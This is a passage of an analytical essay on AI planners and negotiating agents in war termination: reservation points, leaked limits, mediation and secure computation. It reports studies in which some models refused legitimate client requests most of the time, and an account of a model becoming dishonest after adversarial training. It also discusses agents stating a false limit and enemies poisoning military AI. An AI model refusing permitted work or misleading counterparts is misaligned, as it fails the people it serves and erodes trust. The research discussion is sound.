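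In *Logics of War*, the political scientist Weisiger found that the effect of fighting on a state's aims depends on why the war began. Leaders who expected an easy victory usually learn quickly that they were wrong, after fairly few deaths. But states that attack to prevent their own decline tend to have ambitious aims and keep them when the fighting goes badly. Some of their opponents take the attack as proof that the attacker will remain aggressive, and demand unconditional surrender.

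A leader who keeps the same demand after a defeat may still have learned from it. A's leader earlier needed a treaty that gave him about 0.58, because he expected a 40 percent chance that B would attack again and leave him with 0.25. After the failed offensive, fighting on is worth only 0.35. But if the failure also leaves B stronger and the chance of a new attack rises to 70 percent, he still needs 0.58, because 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.7 × 0.25 is about 0.35. A planner that tracked only the chance of winning would advise him to accept 0.40.

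### Three ways to keep the minimum current

A government can give the minimum an expiry date, let the planner recalculate it, or list events after which the planner must ask the leader again. Suppose A's offensive fails on day 5, and B offers 0.40 on day 6:

| Design | What the planner does on day 6 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum of 0.45, valid for 30 days | Recommends refusing, and would do so until day 30 | Ignores news between reviews |
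| Minimum recalculated from the latest forecast | Recommends accepting | The minimum moves without the leader's decision |
| Fixed minimum, with events that require a new question | Puts the offer and the new forecast to the leader | Misses events that nobody listed |

An expiry date is most useful for catching slow changes, such as a public growing tired of the war, that no single event would reveal. It also needs a rule for what happens when it passes. If the old figure stays in force until somebody replaces it, the date has no effect. The government could instead programme the planner to stop recommending refusals and new offensives until the leader renews the figure, while continuing defensive planning.

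Recalculation is the fastest method, and it works well for quantities that military staff already forecast, but it cannot detect a change in how the leader weighs deaths against territory. A's leader once judged 10,000 further deaths to be as bad as losing a tenth of the province. After seeing 15,000 soldiers die, he may judge the next 10,000 deaths to be much worse, but the rule will keep using the old exchange rate.

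With the third design, the quality of the list matters most. It should include a change of leader or coalition, a guarantor's withdrawal, and the destruction of anything the packages promise. It should also include any offer that falls between the minimum the leader last confirmed and the one the planner now calculates, as 0.40 does here, and changes in the forecast, such as one that moves the calculated minimum by 0.05. The staff should measure that movement from the last figure the leader confirmed. If they measured it from the previous day's figure, five daily shifts of 0.02 could move the minimum by 0.10 without prompting a question.

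The three designs work better together. The planner can recalculate every day and use the result to decide when to question the leader, while still basing its recommendations on the last figure he confirmed. An expiry date covers cases that the list omits.

### How the planner's forecasts can move the leader's line

Even a leader who confirms every change may be confirming the planner's opinion, because he knows what the province is worth to him but gets the odds and the expected losses from his staff and their software. Overestimating the odds raises the minimum one for one, and leaving out 5,000 future deaths raises it by 0.05 at the leader's own exchange rate. In both cases, he would be demanding more of the province without anyone having decided to.

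A minister is unlikely ever to see some of the influential assumptions, such as how much one can learn from a battle. The staff assumed that a strong army would fail at the offensive 20 percent of the time and a weak one 80 percent. If the planner had used 40 and 60 percent, the same defeat would have lowered A's minimum only to 0.42, and the planner would have advised A to reject B's offer of 0.40 and keep fighting.

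The planner also affects the minimum through the campaigns it finds. If it overlooks a good campaign, a poor offer looks acceptable. The enemy can exploit the planner's influence on the minimum. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect adversaries to poison the data and training of military AI, and to change the problem once the AI becomes good at solving it. If B learned that A's planner gives heavy weight to refusals, B could refuse more often.

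Research from 2026 has concentrated on how leaders use AI advice when they decide whether to start a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish machines that could start a war on their own, through automated self-defence, from decision-support systems that advise the people who decide. With decision-support systems, they worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces. A leader deciding on nuclear use could remain formally in charge while "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that he can neither understand nor audit. They concede that the direct use of AI in these decisions remains speculative. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, similarly argues that decision support could change calculations about violence and thereby the thresholds of warfare.

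AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the opposite view, arguing that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives to an AI and are very unlikely even to consult one about a nuclear strike. This is plausible for a president with minutes to choose. The end of a conventional war is different, because the advice builds up over months of routine staff work. By the time an offer arrives, the briefing papers already contain the forecast that makes it look good or bad, so a leader can keep the decision and still lose control of the advice behind it.

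Contributors to the collection that Erskine and Miller introduce disagree about how the advice affects the person who receives it. Renic argues that decision support prevents leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom to ask the right questions. Vold thinks it could improve strategic reasoning by narrowing and ranking the possible courses of action and by compensating for human fatigue. Narrowing the options can help a leader judge a peace offer, but it is also a risk, since he may never see a settlement that the software ranks twentieth.

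### Checking the forecasts

The simplest safeguard is to present the forecast as a break-even point. With costs of 0.15, fighting on is better than B's offer of 0.40 only if A's chance of winning is above 0.55. The leader can then ask his generals whether they think it is above 0.55, without trusting the planner's estimate of exactly 0.50. He should give his own estimate before he sees the planner's, because he is likely to move towards the planner's once he has seen it.

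A second forecast, from a team with different data and software, shows how much the answer depends on the forecaster. If the two teams put the chance of winning at 0.45 and 0.60, A's minimum lies between 0.30 and 0.45. The leader should see both forecasts, because the offer of 0.40 is acceptable under the first but not the second. Governments may get rival forecasts even without asking for them. Erskine and Miller point out that the 18 organisations in the American intelligence community may each build their own systems and send the president competing assessments.

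The staff can also test the planner for consistent bias. Before the offensive, failure had a probability of 0.4 and would lower A's chance of winning by 0.10, while success had a probability of 0.6 and would raise it by about 0.067, so the expected change was zero. The expected change has to be zero for any honest forecast, because a forecaster who expects to be more optimistic next month should be more optimistic already. If the planner's revisions average upward over many battles, it has been giving too much weight to good news or too little to bad.

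A can also check the planner's forecasts against its record. Suppose the planner gave each of ten attacks a 30 percent chance of failure and six failed. If its forecasts were right and the attacks were independent, six or more failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. But few wars contain ten comparable offensives. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that reliability, transparency and past performance are not enough to evaluate AI command systems that work on probabilities and are often opaque. He proposes asking whether the system fits its environment well enough to produce useful understanding. For A's planner, that means checking whether the present enemy resembles the one in its data.

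Every change in the minimum should be recorded with its cause, such as "down 0.10, chance of winning revised from 0.6 to 0.5 after the failed offensive". A refusal of peace needs the same kind of record as a decision to attack. According to Erskine and Miller, Logan observes in the collection that governments' own documents allow people to hold them to account for unjust and illegal wars, and that AI may replace documented deliberation with uncertainty.

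### Who may list, flag, talk and accept

A planner can take part in ending a war with very different amounts of authority:

| Authority | What the planner does | What can go badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List options | Describes campaigns and settlements, with forecasts | It leaves out the option the leader would have chosen |
| Flag an offer | Reports that an offer appears to meet the minimum | It fails to flag an acceptable offer |
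| Open talks | Contacts the other side or sends a proposal | It shows weakness that the leader wanted to hide |
| Accept | Commits the state to terms | The state cannot keep the promise, or cannot take it back |

A planner that flags acceptable offers needs a current minimum, but it should pass every offer to the leader with its assessment rather than use the minimum as a filter. Missing an acceptable offer is worse than flagging a bad one, which the leader can dismiss. Filtering would also give the planner the power to refuse offers. Governments will probably guard the authority to accept much more carefully than the authority to refuse, although in a war a wrong refusal can kill more people than a wrong acceptance.

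The leader, or an official he names, should approve each contact with the enemy, even though opening talks commits nobody to anything. Slantchev's model suggests that negotiating behaviour can reveal a great deal, and he offers this as a reason why warring states often avoid talks until after an armistice. Software may also misread informal signals. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by Deeks in which a conflict escalates partly because an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot. An AI planner could just as easily miss the meaning of a three-day pause in shelling.

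The decision to accept a settlement belongs to the leader and to whoever must ratify it. A peace offer seldom expires within seconds, so speed, the usual argument for automation, has less force here than when missiles are in the air. A government could reasonably let the planner accept small agreements whose conditions it can define precisely, such as a six-hour truce to collect the wounded or a one-for-one prisoner exchange, because a mistake in these would do little lasting damage.

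American nuclear planning guidance from 2024 offers an official precedent for leaving the decision to end a military action to people. The guidance, which Erskine and Miller quote, keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. This covers both actions that inform the decision and those that carry it out. If a government applied the same standard to peace terms, a person would have to review the forecasts used to set the minimum acceptable terms and approve the final settlement.

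The authority also has to be revocable. The US Defense Department adopted governability as one of its principles in 2020, and according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, this principle requires protocols for deactivating a system. The report also warns that too much AI in military decisions can lead to unintended clashes and leave less room for timely diplomacy. Switching off A's planner during talks would stop its recommendations, but the government would need a separate order to cancel the offensive already under way.

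### Leaving the bottom line to human judgement

Some scholars would keep the reservation point out of the software altogether. The best-known argument for human judgement in this field is Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), which treats a decision as a combination of data, prediction, judgement and action. As machine learning makes prediction easier, the other three become more valuable. Judgement here means deciding what outcomes are worth. In an example from the National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

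Their 2020 essay calls the definition of the utility function, the formula for how good each outcome is, the consummate act of judgement. It also separates judgements that people can specify in advance from those they can't. Once a commander has defined exactly when to take an action, a machine can apply the rule to thousands of cases. When each case is different, people have to judge each prediction as it comes. The essay sorts military tasks by this distinction and by the amount of data available:

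| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement defined in advance** | Machines do better, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Leaders rarely have to decide when to end a war, no two wars provide comparable data, and the values involved are in dispute. The argument for leaving the minimum acceptable terms unspecified is therefore that no leader can set a good rule for a decision he has not yet faced. On this view, the AI planner should predict what each campaign would bring, and the leader should decide whether the campaign is worth it. This would also keep those terms out of a system that the enemy might penetrate, and let the leader stay vague about them when that is politically useful.

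A planner that ranks campaigns against peace offers has a minimum even if no one entered one. If B offers 0.40 and the planner recommends another offensive, it has placed A's minimum above 0.40. A's leader needs 0.35, but a planner instructed to maximise the chance of victory would refuse 0.90 because it treats every compromise as a failure, and one instructed to minimise casualties would accept 0.05. In Payne's crisis games, models with no stated minimum never made a concession, although the rules gave them little reason to.

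Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument does not really support leaving the minimum blank either. If people should decide what outcomes are worth, a leader who does not do so has passed the decision to a programmer or to the training data. Their distinction between prediction and judgement does count against setting the minimum once and applying it until the war ends. It favours having the leader state what he values, see the forecast and confirm the result as the war changes. They also wrote when AI mostly meant prediction from data, before language models that argue and choose were in wide use. Today's models will readily produce a judgement about peace terms if nobody supplies one, so leaving the minimum blank is more dangerous than it was in 2020.

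A planner doesn't need a minimum acceptable offer if it only answers questions such as "What would we lose in this attack, and how likely is it to succeed?" and never compares attacking with stopping. This limit is hard to maintain, because a planner asked for its five best options out of thousands must already rank them by something. The staff can look for an implicit minimum by keeping the military situation the same and raising only the enemy's offer, in small steps from 0.05 of the province to 0.95. The implicit minimum is the offer at which the planner switches from recommending an attack to recommending a settlement. The leader can then decide whether he agrees with it.

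## Testing for overlap without revealing the bottom line

A's staff can find their planner's implicit reservation value by raising a hypothetical enemy offer in small steps until the planner recommends peace. An enemy who stole a copy of the planner could run the same test. If B learned that A's reservation value is 0.45, it would offer only 0.45 of the province, although it would have conceded up to 0.80. Secrecy can therefore be worth as much as 0.35 of the province to A. But while both sides keep their limits secret, neither can be sure that a settlement acceptable to both exists.

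### Why states hide and misstate their limits

According to Fearon, states on the edge of war do not simply tell each other what they would fight for and then settle, because each side also wants the best settlement it can get and so has a reason to exaggerate.

In one version of his model, B can announce its limit before A makes a demand, and the announcement does not directly change B's payoff. If A demanded less whenever B sounded determined, B would always sound determined, whatever its real limit, and A would learn nothing. So A makes the same demand whatever B says, and war is as likely as it would have been without the announcement.

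Fearon finds the same problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to say it whether or not it was true. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly he backed Austria because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. This secrecy made it harder for Germany to learn Britain's position. The British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

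A signal is more believable if a less determined state would not want to send it. Mobilising troops or staking a leader's standing at home can work this way, but can also lead to war. A government gives up almost nothing when its AI agent sends a message, so an enemy has little reason to believe the agent's claims about the government's limit. A's planner should be just as sceptical of claims from B's agent.

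The size of a demand may still carry information. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) analyses a model similar to Fearon's in which a higher demand makes a state look more willing to fight, even though making the demand carries no penalty. This happens when the two sides share the benefits of avoiding war, unlike in Fearon's simplest game. B may therefore learn something from A's opening demand even if it ignores everything A's agent says in support of it.

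### Four ways for a limit to get out

The negotiating agent can give the limit away in words. It might state the number, describe its government as flexible, or include in a draft treaty a concession it meant to hold back. Even if the agent only says that it cannot discuss A's minimum for the port, B learns that A would accept less than the whole port.

B can infer A's limit from the offers alone. Suppose the agent opens at 0.70 and with each new offer gives up 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit. Its next two offers are 0.625 and 0.5725, so B sees concessions of 0.075 and 0.0525, the second 70 percent of the first. From this B can work out that each step covers 30 percent of the remaining distance, that the distance was 0.25 at the start, and that A's limit is 0.45. The agent can avoid this by conceding irregular amounts, or by tying each concession to something B has just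 given up. Similarly, if A lowers its offer on the evening after every lost battle, B can estimate how much A will concede after each defeat.

Military conduct is harder to disguise. If Arvia's army stops at four districts with fresh reserves and an open road ahead, Beland can guess that Arvia's leader is satisfied with four. The planner could choose a stopping line that also makes military sense, such as a river, or keep units positioned for an advance it does not intend to make. It could also attack further just to conceal the limit, but soldiers would die for a bargaining advantage, so the leader, not the planner, should make that decision.

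An enemy could also steal the file that holds the limit. If a government stores the inputs used to calculate the limit instead of the limit itself, a theft does more damage, because the enemy learns which defeats would lower the limit and by how much.

### Models with instructions to keep a secret

An agent can respect its limit, as most models did in the price negotiations, and still reveal it to the other side. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how well 13 language models protect a client's secrets. In each scenario, a client gives the agent a private briefing, and the agent then talks to another language model whose interests may conflict with the client's. One client is asking $15,000 for a used car but would accept $12,000. She does not want the buyer to learn her minimum or that she is keen to sell. Other scenarios contain only reasonable requests, such as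 a client asking for a summary of her own notes, so that an agent cannot score well by refusing everything.

Software searched the transcripts for the secrets, and other models judged whether the agent had failed its client. Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20 percent of the original scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75 percent, mostly by refusing legitimate requests, and GLM-4.6 fell in between. Li and Shi then wrote new scenarios and ran most of the models on them:

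| Share of conversations in which the agent | Nine better models, original scenarios | The same group, new scenarios | Three refusing models, original scenarios | The same group, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed a secret | 12% | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Revealed a private limit | 2% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Refused a legitimate request | 14% | 9% | 67% | 82% |

The rise from 2 to 9 percent partly reflects a different mix of scenarios, because the original set included extra cooperative requests, in which there was less to leak. The 9 percent figure is probably the better guide for an agent that mostly deals with opponents. A government negotiating one treaty could not tolerate that rate, though a company negotiating thousands of phone bills might. The three models that refused kept the limit secret, but an agent that won't summarise its own minister's notes isn't much use in peace talks.

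Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for the agents. One requires the agent to treat the other side's credentials and deadlines as tactics, and another requires offers to stay strictly inside the private limit. A third requires the agent to decline in general terms, because even "I can neither confirm nor deny" reveals that there is something to hide. The rules made no consistent difference to the nine better models and made the three refusing models worse. They also caused a new error, in which the agent mistook its own client for the opponent in 9 of 12 trials. Labeling each message with its reader reduced this to 3.

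Neither the rules nor several kinds of training produced a model that both rarely leaked and rarely refused without cause. Li and Shi regard this trade-off as structural, but most of their training experiments used models with only 8 billion parameters, so there is less evidence that larger models face it. The opponents were all language models, and a skilled human interrogator might extract more information.

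The surest way to protect the limit is to withhold it from the agent, because an instruction to keep it secret could fail.

### Estimating the enemy's limit

A's planner also needs to know what B would concede. Suppose it thinks B's limit is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.80. If A demands 0.60, B will certainly accept. If A demands 0.80, there is an even chance that B will refuse, leaving A with the 0.45 it expects from fighting on. The average result of demanding 0.80 is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.625, so a planner that maximises A's expected result will run an even chance of more war to gain an average of 0.025 of the province. If it put the chance of the higher limit at 40 percent, the average would be 0.59 and it would demand 0.60, so a difference of ten percentage points in the estimate can decide whether the war continues.

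*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 13 models make and use such estimates. Each model bargained over a price 1,800 times against a simulated counterpart whose limit, urgency and bargaining style were hidden. Because the researchers had programmed the counterpart, they could compare each model's guesses with the true values.

Twelve of the models closed more than 93 percent of the possible deals, but they earned very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69 percent of the available gain, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured 52 percent, although it almost never missed a deal. A fixed rule that gave up 30 percent of the remaining distance with each offer captured 39 percent and beat the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini.

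The agents reported their estimates of the counterpart's limit and style in every round, but none of the leading models reduced its overall error over ten rounds. The counterpart's prices moved toward its limit by a share of the remaining distance, with some random variation, so a careful observer could have learned from them. The largest errors were about the counterpart's style, not its limit. All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages contained real clues to its style than when they did not. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the agents to concede too much.

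The researchers then gave some agents the best possible estimate of each hidden trait, as correct probabilities. This closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal strategy, and 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When told the actual traits, Opus 4.7 outperformed the near-optimal strategy. A strong opponent can therefore gain far more from a leaked limit than from guessing well. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of help.

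Peace terms cover more than a price, and agents also have trouble using what they know when they bargain over several issues. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. Informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and usually correctly. But when only the seller had the summary, it used the information to please the buyer and asked for little in return. The seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is the ideal.

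The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making each agent write down, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in exchange. The deals were no more efficient, and the share of talks that failed among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 percent.

A government should therefore have ordinary code turn the estimate of the enemy's limit into a demand, and use the language model to phrase it. In the car experiment, when both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.10 to 1.15, and the deals came closer to the point where neither could gain without the other losing. So two governments might tell each other which issues matter most to them while keeping their limits secret.

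### The deals that private limits rule out

Better agents would not fully solve the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can close every beneficial deal when both limits are private. Their theorem applies to a buyer and a seller who can each walk away, receive no outside subsidy, and cannot be sure beforehand that a beneficial deal exists.

Suppose an honest mediator collects both sides' limits and sets the price halfway between them. A seller with a limit of 0.40 can report 0.42 instead. This raises the price by 0.01 whenever there is a deal, and she loses only the deals with buyers whose limits lie between 0.40 and 0.42, which were worth almost nothing to her. The buyer has the same reason to report a limit that is too low. If both exaggerate, the mediator will miss some overlaps that exist.

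If each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The halfway rule achieves this if the seller reports two thirds of her limit plus 1/4 and the buyer reports two thirds of his plus 1/12. Each strategy is the best response to the other. If the seller's limit is 0.40 and the buyer's is 0.60, they report about 0.52 and 0.48, and the mediator finds no overlap. If the buyer's limit is 0.70 instead, he reports 0.55, and they trade at about 0.53.

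A beneficial deal exists in half of all cases. The gap is at least 1/4 in (3/4)² / 2 = 9/32 of all cases, so the procedure closes 9/16 of the beneficial deals. The 7/16 it misses, about 44 percent, are the deals with the smallest gains. If every beneficial deal closed, the average gain over all cases would be 1/6. Under the best procedure it is 9/64, about 84 percent of that.

In a war, the missing 16 percent understates the harm because a leader's limit reflects only the losses he counts. The calculation therefore leaves out the deaths of people neither leader cares about.

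### When talks can guarantee peace

War differs from a sale in two ways that affect the theorem. Fighting always causes losses, so both sides know that some settlement is better than war, whereas there may be no price that both a buyer and a seller would accept. States can also back out of an agreement at any stage, including after they have learned something about the enemy from the talks. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, account for both differences and derive results that hold for every possible bargaining procedure.

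If the sides are unsure only about each other's costs, some procedures can guarantee peace. In the war between A and B, both agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning. Whatever their costs, A's limit is therefore at most 0.60 and B will concede at least 0.60, so a settlement that gives A exactly 0.60 suits both. This works without either side disclosing anything, because the terms do not depend on what either claims about its costs.

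Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous. Fey and Ramsay show that when the sides are uncertain about each other's strength and the costs of war are low, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. Suppose that A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. War destroys a fifth of the province's value. Two equally strong sides would each expect half of what is left, or 0.40. A strong side facing a weak one would expect 0.64, and the weak side 0.16. A strong side that does not know its opponent's strength therefore expects the average of 0.40 and 0.64, which is 0.52, so a mediator would need 1.04 of the province to satisfy two strong sides.

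*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) states that talks can guarantee peace only if the prize is large enough to give each side what it would expect from war at its strongest. A mediator who has ruled out war can't punish a weak side for claiming to be strong, so every side must get as much as a strong one. In the example, an outside power could cover the shortfall with aid worth 0.04 of the province's value. Talks could also guarantee peace without aid if war destroyed a quarter of the province, because a strong side would then expect about 0.49 from war and both sides would accept half. But if each leader felt only a third of that destruction, a strong side's leader would expect about 0.60 from war, and talks could no longer guarantee peace.

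### A mediator who keeps both secrets

If nobody can guarantee peace, a mediator can still make war less likely. In Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's *Mediation and Peace* (2015), a mediator meets each side privately, asks whether it is strong or weak, and then proposes a settlement that either side may refuse. The mediator turns out to do as well as an arbitrator who could enforce the terms. With the numbers above, the best method is as follows:

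| What the sides report in private | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.64 for the strong side 69% of the time, and an equal split 31% of the time |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split 43% of the time, and ends the talks 57% of the time |

A strong side that knew its opponent was weak would refuse an equal split, because it could expect 0.64 from war. But the mediator also proposes equal splits to two strong sides, so the strong side can infer only that its opponent is strong with a probability of about 58 percent. Fighting is then worth 0.58 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.64, or about 0.50, no better than the offer. A weak side can admit its weakness to the mediator because the enemy will not always find out.

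The mediator also has to be willing to end the talks. A weak side that reports honestly expects 0.45. If the mediator never ended the talks, a weak side could expect 0.55 by claiming to be strong. Because the mediator ends them in 57 percent of the cases where both sides claim strength, lying also yields only 0.45. As a result, war breaks out in about 14 percent of all cases, always between two strong sides.

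Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may do no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to quitting. A diplomat would find it very hard to abandon talks because of a lottery result. A computer program could follow the rule, but the governments might restart the talks a week later, and a weak side that expected this would have less reason to be honest. The model also assumes a neutral mediator who wants only to minimise the chance of war. A state that mediates usually has its own interests, and might use or pass on what it hears.

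Confidential mediation adds less when the secrets concern costs rather than strength. Fey and Ramsay found that it had no advantage over direct talks, and Hörner and colleagues attribute that result to this difference.

### A test that answers only yes or no

Two governments that trust no mediator could use secure computation, a branch of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. If A entered 0.45 and B entered 0.80, both would learn only that their limits overlap. No mediator could steal the limits, but either government could still enter a false one. If A entered 0.65 and B entered 0.60, each hoping for a better deal later, the result would be "no overlap", although their true limits overlap by 0.35. Both might believe the result and go back to fighting.

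Repeated tests would also reveal B's limit. If A could run the test as often as it liked, it might enter 0.50, 0.75, 0.875, 0.8125 and 0.78125. If B's limit were 0.80, the answers would be yes, yes, no, no and yes, and A would know that the limit lies between 0.78 and 0.81. The governments would need to agree in advance on how often they could run the test, perhaps once a month, and each leader would have to approve the number his side enters.

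A yes/no test works better on a specific proposal. Suppose the software proposes 0.60, each side privately accepts or refuses, and the software announces only whether both accepted. Neither side can change the terms by lying, so A should accept whenever 0.60 is better than fighting on. If the test fails, a side that accepted learns that the other refused, while a side that refused learns nothing about the other's answer. If the governments expect another proposal next week, each also has a reason to refuse this one and wait for something better.

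If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a single proposal of 0.50 produces half of the mutually beneficial deals and captures 75 percent of the possible gains. The best procedure captures 84 percent, but with a single proposal neither side has a reason to exaggerate or needs to calculate how much the other is exaggerating.

For Arvia and Beland, the software could test a whole package of four districts with a guarantee, and both leaders would accept. It could not have found this package by asking each side only for its limit on territory, because those limits do not overlap. Somebody must therefore choose promising packages before the test, and could base the choice on the priorities that the two sides share openly or on a mediator's estimate.

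### Giving the negotiator a harder limit

A government can also protect its true limit by giving its negotiating agent a higher one. Suppose A's leader would accept 0.45, but his staff tell the agent to accept no less than 0.60. If B extracts that number, A still gets 0.60 as long as B is willing to concede that much. But if B will concede at most 0.55, the agent will refuse every settlement between 0.45 and 0.55, even though both sides would have been better off with any of them than with war.

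Suppose that negotiations end halfway between the agent's limit and B's. A's result would then depend on B's limit as follows:

| B would concede up to | Agent's limit is 0.45 | Agent's limit is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | No deal, and A expects 0.45 from fighting on |
| 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Average if all three are equally likely | 0.57 | 0.60 |

A gains about 0.03 on average from the tighter limit, but accepts a one in three chance of a war that both sides wanted to avoid. If B's staff also tighten their agent's limit by 0.15, the agents reach a deal only in the last case, at 0.625. A's average then falls to 0.51, which is worse than if neither side had tightened its limit.

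Officials can also harden a limit several times. A leader whose real minimum is 0.45 may add 0.05 before he tells his minister, who adds another 0.05 before telling the staff, who do the same when they instruct the agent. The agent's limit is then 0.60, although nobody decided on a margin of 0.15. To prevent this, one office should set the margin and record both the real minimum and the agent's limit.

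A harder limit does harm mainly when the agent has the power to refuse offers. If the agent can only pass offers to the leader, B's offer of 0.50 reaches him and he can accept it. The agent should respond to every offer in the same way, for example by promising an answer within two days. If it rejected low offers at once and referred only the serious ones, B could work out A's true limit from which offers were referred.

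The planner, however, needs the true limit, or it would advise against offers such as 0.55 that the leader would accept. The planner and the negotiator should be given different numbers, and the planner should run on a separate system that has no contact with the enemy. It can send the negotiator a demand or a list of permitted offers, without the calculation behind them. It should not send a new list automatically after each battle, because B could infer the limit from the changes.

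The two systems still have to act consistently. If the negotiator insists on 0.60 while the army digs in as though the war were over, B will believe the army. Someone who knows both numbers, probably a senior official rather than either system, has to check that the military plan does not contradict the negotiating position.

Giving the negotiator a separate number also raises a question of honesty. An agent whose instructions set the limit at 0.60 may sincerely tell B that its government cannot accept less. If the leader then signs at 0.50, B will discount everything the agent says afterwards, including its promises about how A will carry out the treaty. The agent could avoid this without making a false statement by declining to discuss limits. Training a model to be both tough and truthful may be difficult. According to Anthropic's account of its Claude Opus models, cited by Li and Shi,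 training against adversarial opponents contributed to dishonesty in one version. The next version, trained without them, was more honest but easier for others to cheat.
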